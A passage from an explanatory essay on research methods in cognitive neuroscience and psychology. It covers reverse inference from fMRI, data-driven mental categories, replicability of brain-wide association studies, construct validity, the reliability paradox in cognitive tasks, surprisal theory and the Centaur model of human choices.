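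Everyone in this dispute can choose favourable examples. Krakauer and colleagues describe four in detail, three of which draw on their own research. Krakauer admitted to Rutt that citing the Parkinson's study was "a little bit self-serving". Researchers understandably cite the work they know best, but examples chosen this way are weak evidence about neuroscience as a whole.

Some fish find prey in the dark by producing a weak electric field and sensing how objects distort it. For years, physiologists tried to study this by distorting the field across the fish's whole body. Fish treat that kind of distortion as a signal from another fish, so the physiologists were studying communication instead of hunting. Behavioural work revealed the mistake. Malcolm MacIver and others tracked fish catching prey, calculated what their brains would sense, and found that prey affect only a small patch of the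 body. When experimenters imitated these small distortions, they found that the hindbrain processes them differently from whole-body ones.

The fourth case is how people adjust their movements when, for example, an experimenter shifts the cursor they are controlling by hand. Many researchers thought the cerebellum gradually corrected the error, an idea that owed much to Marr's early theory. Behavioural experiments showed that people also use deliberate strategies and learn from success, and that how much each contributes depends on the instructions and feedback people receive. Researchers who recorded only from the cerebellum could have mistaken one part of the learning for all of it.

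Someone who favours starting with the brain could cite grid cells, the shortage of dopamine in Parkinson's disease and Seung's prediction that certain fly cells detect shapes. These examples would be no more representative than the ones that began with behaviour, because famous discoveries are the ones that worked. Little is written about psychological theories that led physiologists to search for cells that didn't exist, or about ten years of recordings that nobody could interpret.

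A fair tally would include such failures. Suppose 900 projects began with the brain and 18 of them led to a major discovery, while 100 began with behaviour and 4 did. Starting with the brain would have produced more discoveries, but starting with behaviour would have succeeded twice as often, at 4 per cent against 2 per cent. The comparison should also include costs, because spending a year testing how well patients trace a star in a mirror is much cheaper than mapping a connectome.

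Anyone studying where discoveries began would have to decide what counts as a discovery before looking at how it was made. They could take a random sample of grants from a certain period and follow them for twenty years. Judges who didn't know the purpose of the study could then record where each important idea came from, what the researchers needed to interpret it and what evidence later confirmed it. The judges would need laboratory notebooks and grant proposals as well as published papers, because papers often present the work in a more logical order than it happened in.

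The judges would still disagree about some cases. They would classify the dopamine discovery as behaviour first if they started with Kamin's rats, and as brain first if they started with Schultz's recordings. H.M.'s surgery came before Milner's tests, but much of what scientists learned came from the tests. Recording the behavioural and neural contributions separately would be more useful than giving each discovery a single label.

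A randomised trial would avoid some of these problems. A funder could choose a dozen little-studied behaviours and assign two laboratories to each, one to start by analysing the behaviour and the other by recording from the brain. After five years, both would predict what the animals would do in new situations and after damage to particular cells. The trial would be slow and expensive, but it would compare the two starting points without letting either side pick problems it had already solved.

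## Inferring mental processes from human brain scans

Surgeons rarely have a reason to put electrodes into a healthy person's brain, so much of what neuroscientists know about the working human brain comes from scanners. When neurons become more active, blood flow to them increases and brings more oxygen than they use. Blood's magnetic properties vary slightly with how much oxygen it carries, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures this difference. The signal peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire. Scanners typically measure it in cubes two or three millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

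The whole brain is active all the time, so a scan of someone reading doesn't reveal which activity has to do with reading. Researchers therefore scan people during two tasks and subtract:

activity due to a process = activity in a task that uses it − activity in a similar task that doesn't

In one well-known case, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere was more active when people looked at words than at checkerboards. Laurent Cohen and colleagues concluded that the patch identifies the visual forms of words.

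But words, unlike checkerboards, contain letters, can be pronounced, and mean something. To attribute the extra activity to word forms, researchers need a theory of what people do when they see a word and which parts of this they also do when they see a checkerboard. They can test the theory with a closer comparison, such as words against meaningless strings of letters, but choosing that comparison also requires a theory. Subtraction also assumes that adding one process leaves the others unchanged. If people look harder at words, the result will include activity from that extra effort.

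### Reasoning backwards from activity

After enough experiments of this kind, researchers began to reason in the opposite direction, taking activity in a region as a sign of a mental process that earlier studies had linked to it. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference and described an "epidemic" of it. In one of his examples, scans showed activity in the striatum when people punished partners who had cheated them in an economic game. The researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding, because other studies had linked the striatum to reward. Another team compared activity in the same region in rats suckling pups and rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

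As a matter of logic, this is like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet. Someone may have washed the street. But a wet street is still some evidence of rain, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence a scan provides:

P(language | active) = P(active | language) × P(language) ÷ [P(active | language) × P(language) + P(active | no language) × P(no language)]

Here P(language | active) is the probability that a task involves language, given that a particular region is active. P(language) is the probability that the task involves language, as judged before we see the scan.

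He took the region to be a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech. To estimate how often it is active, he searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the region | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the region | 703 | 2,154 |

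The region was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, or 19.1 per cent, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, or 8.5 per cent. For someone who began by thinking language as likely as not, the rule gives

0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

Activity in the brain's most famous language area raises the probability that a person is processing language from 0.5 to about 0.7. The Bayes factor, which is the area's rate of activation in language tasks divided by its rate in other tasks, is 2.3. Statisticians conventionally regard values below 3 as weak evidence.

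Even this is generous, because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that the task was not designed to involve, and the starting probability should then be lower. If it is 0.1, the same activity raises it only to 0.2, so language is still unlikely to be involved. But the database may make Broca's area look less selective than it is, because people in a "non-language" experiment may read instructions or silently name what they see.

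The size of the region also affects the strength of the evidence. Poldrack found a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a cube 28 millimetres wide.

Activity is least informative in regions that respond to many tasks. Suppose a region is active in 20 per cent of studies of disgust. If it is active in only 2 per cent of other studies, finding it active raises the probability of disgust from 0.5 to 0.91. If it is active in 16 per cent of the others, the probability rises only to 0.56, and if it is active in 20 per cent of them, its activity provides no evidence of disgust. *Appendix G* of Andy's Brain Book, an online guide to brain imaging, reports that about 20 per cent of all studies find activity in the anterior cingulate, a region near the midline, and that these studies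 vary widely in design.

The insula is another region that becomes active in many kinds of task, but people have still used its activity to infer what someone is thinking or feeling. In the slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes claims about American voters that prompted a letter to a newspaper in 2007. One was that people who disliked the politician John Edwards responded to his picture with "feelings of disgust, evidenced by increased activity in the insula".

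Poldrack pointed out that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. A slow answer may be a sign of emotion, difficulty or a wandering mind. But the two kinds of evidence can support each other. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people who were considering moral dilemmas and inferred from activity in several brain regions that some dilemmas engaged emotion. In those dilemmas, people also took longer to approve of an act, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, than to reject it. In less personal dilemmas, they took longer to reject the act. If a scan has a Bayes factor of 2.3 and the response times independently have a Bayes factor of 3, together they raise the probability that a mental process was engaged from 0.5 to 0.87.

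### Larger databases and pattern decoding

Researchers have since improved on Poldrack's estimate by using more studies and finer measurements. BrainMap has grown, and *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (2024) drew on 7,937 of its studies of healthy adults. Neurosynth, a newer tool, automatically collects the brain locations that papers report and the words they use. Given a map of activity, it lists the most probable terms, allowing for how often papers without those terms report the same locations. *AuthorSynth* used Neurosynth's basic set of 525 psychological terms. A researcher can therefore compare hundreds of possible processes at once, instead of considering only the one that came to mind.

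Decoding, which Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) define as using imaging data to classify mental activity, can also use patterns within a region. Suppose two neighbouring cubes of tissue have activity levels of 3 and 1 when someone looks at a face, and 1 and 3 when the person looks at a house. The average is 2 both times, so averaging over the region would show no difference. A decoder that subtracts the second cube's activity from the first's gets 2 for faces and −2 for houses. Real decoders take a weighted sum over thousands of cubes. A computer finds the best weights from scans that researchers have labelled, and the researchers then test the decoder on new scans.

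The decoder can use any difference between the two sets of scans, including differences irrelevant to the research question. If the greedy choices in an experiment are also the difficult ones, a decoder of "greed" may be detecting difficulty. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) warns that conclusions from a single study may reflect only its particular task, and recommends decoding across many studies. A decoder that recognises working memory whether people are remembering letters, faces or positions is less likely to be detecting something specific to letters.

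This makes reverse inference much safer, but a psychologist still has to supply the labels. If "working memory" covers two separate processes, a decoder can learn to recognise both and give them the same label. Accurate decoding also doesn't show that a label stands for a basic mental process. A decoder might well learn to distinguish people playing chess from people playing draughts, even though playing chess is not a basic mental process.

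### Deriving mental categories from brain data

If psychology's inherited terms fit the brain badly, as Buzsáki complains, researchers could try to derive better ones from the scans. Beam, Potts and colleagues, in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021), attempted this with 18,155 papers. They divided the brain into 118 structures and recorded which of them each paper reported as active. They also searched the papers for 1,683 terms, such as "face", "retrieval" and "emotional memory". For each term and structure, they calculated

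association = log [share of papers with both ÷ (share with the term × share with the structure)]

"Fear", for instance, occurred in about 11 per cent of the papers. If 10 per cent reported activity in the left amygdala, about 1.1 per cent would have both by chance. If 3.3 per cent actually had both, the ratio would be 3. A ratio of 1 gives an association of zero, and anything higher gives a positive one.

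A computer then grouped structures with similar associations, and Beam and colleagues gave each group the terms most consistently associated with it. With six groups, the categories were memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. "Manipulation" combined perceiving a stimulus with responding to it, which psychologists usually treat as separate stages. Emotion terms were spread across memory, reward and cognition instead of forming their own category.

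Beam and colleagues compared these six categories with two frameworks written by experts: the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a list of basic mental functions that the US National Institute of Mental Health drew up for research on mental illness, and the standard American manual of psychiatric disorders. In papers left out of the analysis, the six categories best predicted which terms a paper used from the structures it reported as active. Their advantage over RDoC was modest. When the researchers predicted structures from terms instead, it was roughly 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers also tested how well each category's typical pattern described single papers. The new categories and RDoC both did better than the psychiatric manual, with no clear advantage for the new categories over RDoC.

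The absence of an emotion category depends on the number of groups, and Beam and colleagues say no number is best. With eight groups instead of six, memory divides into a memory category centred on the hippocampus and an emotion category centred on the amygdala. With 22, there are separate categories for storing memories and recalling them.

The method's independence from psychology is also doubtful. Its terms came from lists that psychologists and psychiatrists had compiled, including RDoC itself. The computer could regroup these terms but could not discover a process that nobody had named. Beam and colleagues repeated the analysis with the terms alone to find out how much the brain data contributed. The resulting categories were more like the experts', so the brain locations had changed the grouping, but that doesn't establish that the new grouping is closer to how the brain divides its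 work.

Using the full text of papers creates another problem. Poldrack observed that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, explained unexpected activity by reverse inference. An author who finds activity in the amygdala and believes it handles fear will probably write about fear, even if the task did not involve fear. The database then records the link between the word and the brain region as if it were a finding. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to look for and report functions that psychologists have already described, but argue that experts who write frameworks have the same bias.

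In *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (2025), Quah, Jo and colleagues grouped maps of whole-brain activity from 19 studies without relying on psychological terms. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies a few underlying patterns that could explain why some maps resemble each other. They found eight such patterns in 37 maps and added a general one common to most tasks. This arrangement fitted the maps better than the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) did, and generally also fitted maps they had held back better. It suggested dividing RDoC's broad category of cognition into several, including attention and working memory. However, Quah and colleagues admit that the overall fit was not good.

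The general pattern shows how psychologists' choices about tasks can affect the result even when the analysis doesn't use their terms. It consisted largely of activity in visual and motor regions, probably because people in scanners usually look at a screen and press a button. The only two maps that didn't share it came from tasks in which people pressed a button when they heard a sound. None of the tasks was designed to study arousal, one of RDoC's main categories, so the analysis couldn't have found a category for it.

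Quah, Pirzada and colleagues followed up with data from individuals instead of group averages in *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, and patterns derived from the data again fitted better than RDoC. How closely a person's activity matched these patterns predicted performance on tests of working memory and reasoning. In a sample that included people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, it was also related to symptom severity, while RDoC's categories had weaker links to symptoms or none. These results are better evidence for the new categories than a good fit to brain maps because they draw on data from outside the scanner, but the researchers needed psychological tests and psychiatric ratings to obtain them.

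These methods may also divide up the brain wrongly. Constable (2026), in *Structure–function relationships across scales*, argues that no fixed map of functional regions exists, because different sets of neurons work together under different conditions. The tens of millions of neurons in a typical region do not all do the same thing. If Constable is right, grouping 118 fixed structures could never produce a clean list of mental functions, whatever words the researchers started with.

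### Linking brains to differences between people

Researchers also use brain scans to study how people differ, for example by testing whether people who score higher on a reasoning test have a thicker cortex in a particular region. The usual measure is the correlation *r*, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 or −1 when they have an exact linear relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.

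*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three collections of scans from about 50,000 people. The main analysis tested how strongly features of 3,928 children's brains correlated with 41 measures of their abilities, mental health and circumstances. The typical correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1 per cent exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second group of children was 0.16, which accounts for about 2.6 per cent of the variation.

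Many earlier studies had reported correlations above 0.2. Marek and colleagues attributed this to small samples, since the median imaging study has about 25 participants. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation is 0.16 or less, every significant result is therefore a large overestimate, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. In samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5 per cent of the associations replicated. A study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 after correcting for the huge number of comparisons. Scanning each of them for one hour, at roughly 1,000 dollars an hour, would cost 9.5 million dollars.

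Combining measurements from the whole brain improves prediction. The best such prediction, of children's scores on a test of acquired knowledge, had a correlation of 0.39 with their actual scores and accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation. This predicts the scores more than it explains them, because the weights the computer gave to different brain connections varied from sample to sample. The scores themselves also come from a psychologist's test.

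In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that whole-brain predictions often need far fewer people. They used scans of about 1,000 young adults and tested their models on people whose data hadn't been used to fit them. Between 75 and 500 people were enough for five of the six measures. The exception was a test of resisting distraction, which has low reliability.

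Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to*, ran the same method on the larger and more varied sample of children. Of 64 associations, 31 per cent replicated when they fitted the predictions to 1,000 children, 14 per cent with 500 and none with 75. They also noted that Spisak and colleagues had chosen age and five closely related tests of ability, which are among the easiest things to predict. Both sides seem right about their own cases. A few hundred people are enough to find a strong association in clean data, but researchers studying a new measure can't know beforehand whether its association with the brain is strong.

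Even these figures may be too optimistic, because both teams repeatedly drew samples from a single dataset instead of scanning new people. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, examine how estimates of replicability can be biased.

Better designs can reduce the number of participants needed, as Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*. Marek and colleagues recommend measuring the same person repeatedly, or before and after a treatment, so that lasting differences between people cancel out. Their findings don't undermine ordinary task subtraction, which also compares each person with themselves. Its effects are much larger, so 25 people can be enough.

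### Whether scans have taught psychologists anything

Some critics think even reliable scans are of little use to psychology. Jarrett (2008), in *Is the brain irrelevant to psychology?*, quotes Fodor, who granted that the mind is somewhere north of the neck but asked, "What exactly turns on knowing how far north?" Max Coltheart and William Uttal have also been sceptical about drawing psychological conclusions from scans. *Mistreating Psychology in the Decades of the Brain* (2010) calls attempts to localise psychological functions misguided, because nobody knows how psychological and biological events cause one another.

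Fodor was right to ask why the location of a mental process should matter to psychology. If neuroscientists found that Baddeley's store for speech sounds was an inch further forward than they had thought, psychologists wouldn't need to change the model. A scan matters to psychology only when rival theories predict different results. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* (2015) describes Richard Henson's proposal for setting up such a test. Suppose one theory holds that two tasks use the same processes, and another holds that one task uses an extra process. If the two tasks produce different patterns of activity, the second theory gains support. This inference assumes that, within the experiment, the same process doesn't take place in different regions. Finding no difference wouldn't give the first theory the same support, because the scanner might have been too coarse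 to detect one. It is also possible that both theories are wrong.

The language researcher Peter Hagoort gave an example in which people rated the same smell differently depending on whether it was labelled "cheese" or "body odour". The label might have changed how they perceived the smell or only how they judged it afterwards, and the ratings fit both explanations. Brain scans showed that the label affected activity in the region that processes smells, which supports the first explanation. But fMRI is slow, so the activity could have changed after the judgement. Inferring perception from activity in that region is also a reverse inference, although a fairly safe one if the region responds to little besides smell.

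Hagoort's other example used scalp electrodes, which track changes in brain activity much faster. When people read that someone spread warm bread with socks, a negative wave appears about 400 milliseconds after the odd word. A grammatical mistake produces a positive wave at about 600 milliseconds, even in nonsense sentences. Hagoort took this as evidence that people process meaning and grammar separately. The different waves suggest that the two kinds of mistake have different effects at some stage, but the same system could produce both responses.

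The best counterexample is probably the categorisation experiment by Mack, Preston and Love, which used brain activity to help decide between two models that could not be distinguished by people's choices alone. The experiment also avoids Fodor's objection, because the comparison depended on whether activity rose and fell with the quantities in each model, and the location of that activity in the brain mattered little.

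Other researchers have tried to make such tests routine. In *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015) used ACT-R, a computer model of the mind with modules for tasks such as seeing and remembering. They used scans to find the brain regions whose activity best matched five of the modules, then checked the matches against two new sets of scans. Once researchers trust the matches, they can test a new ACT-R account of a task against brain activity as well as people's answers and response times, and reject an account that correctly predicts the answers but uses its memory module at the wrong moments.

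## How well psychology's constructs and models hold up when tested

If researchers need psychological models to interpret neural data, a bad model will mislead them. For example, if a test of self-control actually measures eyesight, researchers could scan thousands of people taking it and learn nothing about self-control. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out a way to check for such mistakes.

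An employer can compare driving test scores with later accidents, but no similar record shows how rigid or anxious a person really is. Expert opinion is fallible, so a test that disagrees with a psychiatrist isn't necessarily wrong. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter.

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by the laws in which it appears. Some of these laws connect it to other constructs, and at least some must involve something observable. They called the set of laws a nomological network. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

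Cronbach and Meehl imagined a new test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after being told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In their example, scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. Together, these results fit anxiety much better than ambition, although no single result would have been enough to decide between them.

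Scientists can also replace the measure that first suggested a construct. People once judged temperature by touch. Thermometer readings roughly matched those judgments, but they also gave nearly the same melting point for a material every time, and physicists eventually explained the readings by the motion of molecules. People now trust the thermometer over touch when the two differ.

Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged a weakness in construct validation. When two tests that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify validity using nomological networks, which specify how constructs and measures should relate, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

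### Fifty-nine measures of self-regulation and related traits

Self-regulation is the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of long-term goals. For *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues recruited 522 people online and gave each 37 behavioural tasks and 22 questionnaires. Many of these were supposed to measure self-regulation or part of it, such as impulsivity, and others covered broader abilities and traits. The researchers extracted 193 scores, 129 from the tasks and 64 from the questionnaires.

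Eisenberg and colleagues found only weak correlations between questionnaires and tasks, and could not predict scores on one from scores on the other. If the two measured the same trait, people who describe themselves as impulsive should find it harder to hold back a key press when a signal tells them to stop. The team had to analyse the two kinds of measure separately, and reduced the questionnaires to 12 underlying factors and the tasks to five.

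They then used the factors to predict eight outcomes covering drinking, drug use, smoking, mental health, obesity, and income and life milestones. In people whose outcomes they had not used to fit the model, the questionnaires accounted for an average of 10 per cent of the variation in the outcomes, ranging from 3 to 29 per cent. The tasks accounted for an average of 1 per cent and never more than 6 per cent.

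The questionnaires had an unfair advantage because the outcomes were also self-reported. Someone may tick "impulsive" because they drink heavily, in which case the questionnaire is indirectly measuring drinking. The predictors also differed between outcomes. Emotional control was enough to predict mental health, while binge drinking was related to risk perception, sensitivity to rewards, and willingness to take social and ethical risks.

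Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation isn't a coherent trait. They suggest it may be a label for many situations that have little in common except a conflict between a desire and a goal. A neuroscientist looking for the brain's self-regulation system might therefore find a different system with each task. But this conclusion depends on whether the tasks were good enough to reveal a common trait if one existed.

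### Why a dependable effect can be a poor test

Psychologists use the word "reliable" in two ways. An experimenter calls an effect reliable if it appears in nearly every study. A psychologist who compares individuals calls a test reliable if it ranks people in much the same order each time they take it. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why a task can be excellent in the first sense and poor in the second. The second kind of reliability is

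reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Suppose a task slows everyone by about 100 milliseconds. If people's true scores and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and nothing else changes between sessions, reliability is 400 ÷ (400 + 400) = 0.5. In a more varied group, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 40, the same task with the same error has a reliability of 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 400) = 0.8. Differences between people make an average effect harder to detect, so over the years experimenters have favoured tasks that affect everyone alike, which are bad at telling people apart.

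Hedge and colleagues gave students several well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. The table shows the results for four of the tasks in two groups of about 50 students.

| Task | Score | Reliability in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go: press a key for most letters but not for one | Mistaken presses | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Stroop: report the ink colour of a word that names another colour | Extra time | 0.60 and 0.66 |
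| Flanker: report which way an arrow points when its neighbours point the other way | Extra time | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Stop-signal: respond quickly but hold back after a tone | Time needed to stop | 0.36 and 0.49 |

An impulsivity questionnaire given to the same students had higher reliabilities, between 0.70 and 0.89. The tasks are less reliable partly because their scores come from subtracting one measurement from another. In the first group, response times in the flanker task had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two times had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtracting removes most of the variation between generally fast and generally slow people but keeps the errors in both measurements.

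Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in the early twentieth century:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.6, and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, researchers should expect to observe

0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.447 ≈ 0.27

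Under the true correlation, one ability accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in the other. The observed correlation implies 7 per cent, and in a small study it may well not be statistically significant. Researchers could easily conclude that the two abilities were only weakly related.

A weak correlation between two tasks is therefore poor evidence that they share no construct. In Hedge and colleagues' data, stopping time and mistaken presses in the go/no-go task correlated at 0.52, which rose to 0.90 after the researchers corrected for unreliability. But the correction did not reveal a single ability behind all the tasks. The correlation between the Stroop and flanker delays rose only from 0.14 to 0.25, and some of the other corrected correlations were negative. The corrected figures are rough because they depend on reliability estimates from small groups.

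A low correlation between two tasks also doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms, because correlations across people reflect only how people differ. If a mechanism for resolving conflict worked equally well in everyone, two tasks could depend on it completely without being correlated. Hedge and colleagues found almost no correlation between the Stroop delay and stopping time. Yet when Frederick Verbruggen and colleagues combined the two tasks, people took longer to stop when the word conflicted with its colour than when it was neutral. This suggests that the tasks use overlapping mechanisms despite the near-zero correlation.

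This weakens the part of the case against self-regulation that rests on low correlations between tasks and questionnaires, because those correlations came from individual scores, many of them noisy. It does much less to explain why the tasks failed to predict real-life outcomes such as drinking and smoking. For those predictions, Eisenberg and colleagues used factors that combined many scores, and the factors ranked people consistently when 150 of them repeated all the measures within four months. So the tasks measured something stable, but it had little to do with how much people drank or smoked.

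Better tasks may help to show whether unreliable measurement explains why existing tasks fail to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes two tasks redesigned so that people have to process the conflicting information. One is a flanker task and the other combines the Stroop task with a similar one. Both measured individuals reliably in fewer than 100 trials. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports tests of more than 250 people over several days, in which reliability improved with the number of trials. It also suggests that measuring a lasting trait may take more than one session.

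### Tests with the wrong name

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation*, a 2026 study of German primary-school children, reports both problems in research on self-regulation, where researchers use one name for skills with different content and different names for skills that overlap substantially.

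Eisenberg and colleagues' data contain examples of each. One of their tasks is a fishing game in which each cast can win more money or lose what the player has won so far. Researchers often use it to measure willingness to take risks, but scores on it had no relation to what people said about their own risk-taking. The scores were instead related to those for working memory and decision-making, so good players may be better at working out the odds. Conversely, questionnaires on grit, self-control, goal-setting and thinking about the future all contributed to a single factor, although psychologists often study these traits separately.

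The stop-signal task is supposed to measure inhibition by how long people need to stop. This stopping time loaded on the same factor as the time people need to see something and move a finger, which is not supposed to involve inhibition. The researchers could notice this only because they measured both. With a narrower set of tasks, they would probably have found a separate factor for stopping time and called it "inhibition".

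Such mistakes matter for brain research because scientists interpret a scan according to what the task is supposed to measure. If they find a region that is more active in people who do well at the fishing game, they may report a brain area for risk-taking when they have found one for arithmetic. Buzsáki's complaint about inherited words therefore applies to some quite recent psychological tests. But Eisenberg and colleagues found these mislabelled tests without neural data, by checking whether scores were related in the way the tests' names implied.

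### Findings that have held up

The Stroop effect is among the most dependable findings in psychology. People are slower to name the colour of blue ink when it spells "red" than when it spells "blue". Hedge and colleagues cite Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments to see which effects they could reproduce. The Stroop effect appeared in every attempt, far more often than most of the other effects tested. *Reliability and statistical power* adds that the effect is large enough to show up even in fairly small samples.

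This is strong evidence for a law about behaviour, which any account of how the brain handles words and colours has to explain. It is weaker evidence for a construct such as "cognitive control", because several theories predict the delay. The same task ranked Hedge's students only moderately well, so a researcher can rely on the effect but doubt that the size of a person's delay reveals much about them.

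The drift-diffusion model, which describes quick decisions, offers better support for constructs. According to the model, a person deciding which way an arrow points gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer. The model has three main quantities: how fast the evidence builds up, how much evidence the person needs before answering, and how long seeing and moving take. Cautious people have a high threshold, so they answer more slowly and make fewer mistakes. Researchers can therefore use the model to distinguish caution from slow thinking, which they can't do with average response times.

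Eisenberg and colleagues had a computer sort 129 task scores into factors without using psychologists' views about which scores belonged together. Three of the five factors it found corresponded to the three quantities in the model. After the researchers allowed for unreliability, the five factors accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the scores. The test wasn't independent of the model, since many of the scores were estimates of its quantities. But estimates of caution could have differed unpredictably from task to task. Instead, someone who needed a lot of evidence in one task tended to need a lot in others.

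These quantities are also more useful to a neuroscientist than "self-regulation" is, because each has a definite role in producing a response. A researcher can ask whether the activity of some cells builds up and whether the animal responds when that activity reaches a certain level.

### A theory that fits any result

A psychological theory can also fail by being too flexible. Surprisal theory holds that a word is harder to read the less expected it is:

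difficulty = a × (−log probability of the word in its context) + b

Here *a* is a positive constant and *b* can depend on the words that came before. Researchers can measure difficulty by how long people look at a word, but they can't observe the probability a reader assigns to it, so they use a language model's instead.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, some language model will fit any pattern of reading difficulty. Suppose only three words can follow "The cat chased the", and readers' difficulty is 1 for "mouse", 2 for "dog" and 3 for "tractor". A language model that gives these words probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 fits exactly, because the negative logarithms are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are all 0.59 below the difficulties. If the difficulties of "mouse" and "tractor" were reversed, a model with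 their probabilities swapped would fit equally well. Unless something other than the measured difficulties determines the probabilities, no reading experiment could count against the theory.

Cotterell accepts that nobody who holds the theory thinks just any language model will do. For two decades, most researchers have in effect assumed that the right model is the one that best predicts ordinary text. This makes the theory testable, because a model that gets better at predicting text should also get better at predicting reading times. This held at first, but in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that, beyond a certain size, larger models predicted text better but reading times worse.

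Other researchers have found that the middle layers of large models still match reading times well, so the dispute continues. Cotterell proposes deriving the probabilities from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory. This is close to what Cronbach and Meehl required. A reader's expectations are a construct, and they can't explain reading times if reading times are the only evidence for them.

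### Centaur and the dispute over prediction

Centaur, the language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) wrote out 160 experiments as text, including every choice each participant made. They kept the 70 billion parameters of Llama, an existing language model, fixed. They then added new parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total, and trained these only to predict the participants' responses.

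Binz and colleagues held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what a person chose, so a lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the established cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 per cent. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. Perhaps more uncomfortable for psychologists, Llama without the extra training came close to matching theories they had developed for particular tasks.

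Centaur had one advantage in the comparison because its input included each participant's earlier choices, so it could adjust to that person's habits. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, although psychologists often fit such models to each person separately.

Centaur also did well in unfamiliar experiments. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to a particular planet, but goes to the other 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the player picks an alien who may hand over treasure. If a ship goes to its unusual planet and the player finds treasure there, someone who just repeats whatever led to treasure will choose the same ship again, while someone who understands the routes will switch. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version about magic carpets, which was not in its training data.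 It scored 0.51, against 0.61 for a cognitive model that combined the two strategies (lower scores are better).

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praise the collection of experiments but reject the conclusion that Centaur helps to build a theory of cognition. They object that Binz and colleagues never ran severe tests, which would expose a model that doesn't work like a person. Centaur also lacks the most basic human limits, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Even if it passed severe tests, they think it would give no theoretical insight, because a model can predict behavior without explaining it.

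Orr and colleagues object that models like Centaur don't rule out results as a theory does. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember events better the longer ago they happened, or to recall long lists of words better than short ones. But a model like Centaur would probably predict these patterns well if it were trained on invented data that contained them. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but those of an artificial player with only 35 per cent. This shows that the trained model has learned something particular to people, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same method could have learned the habits of a different species just as easily.

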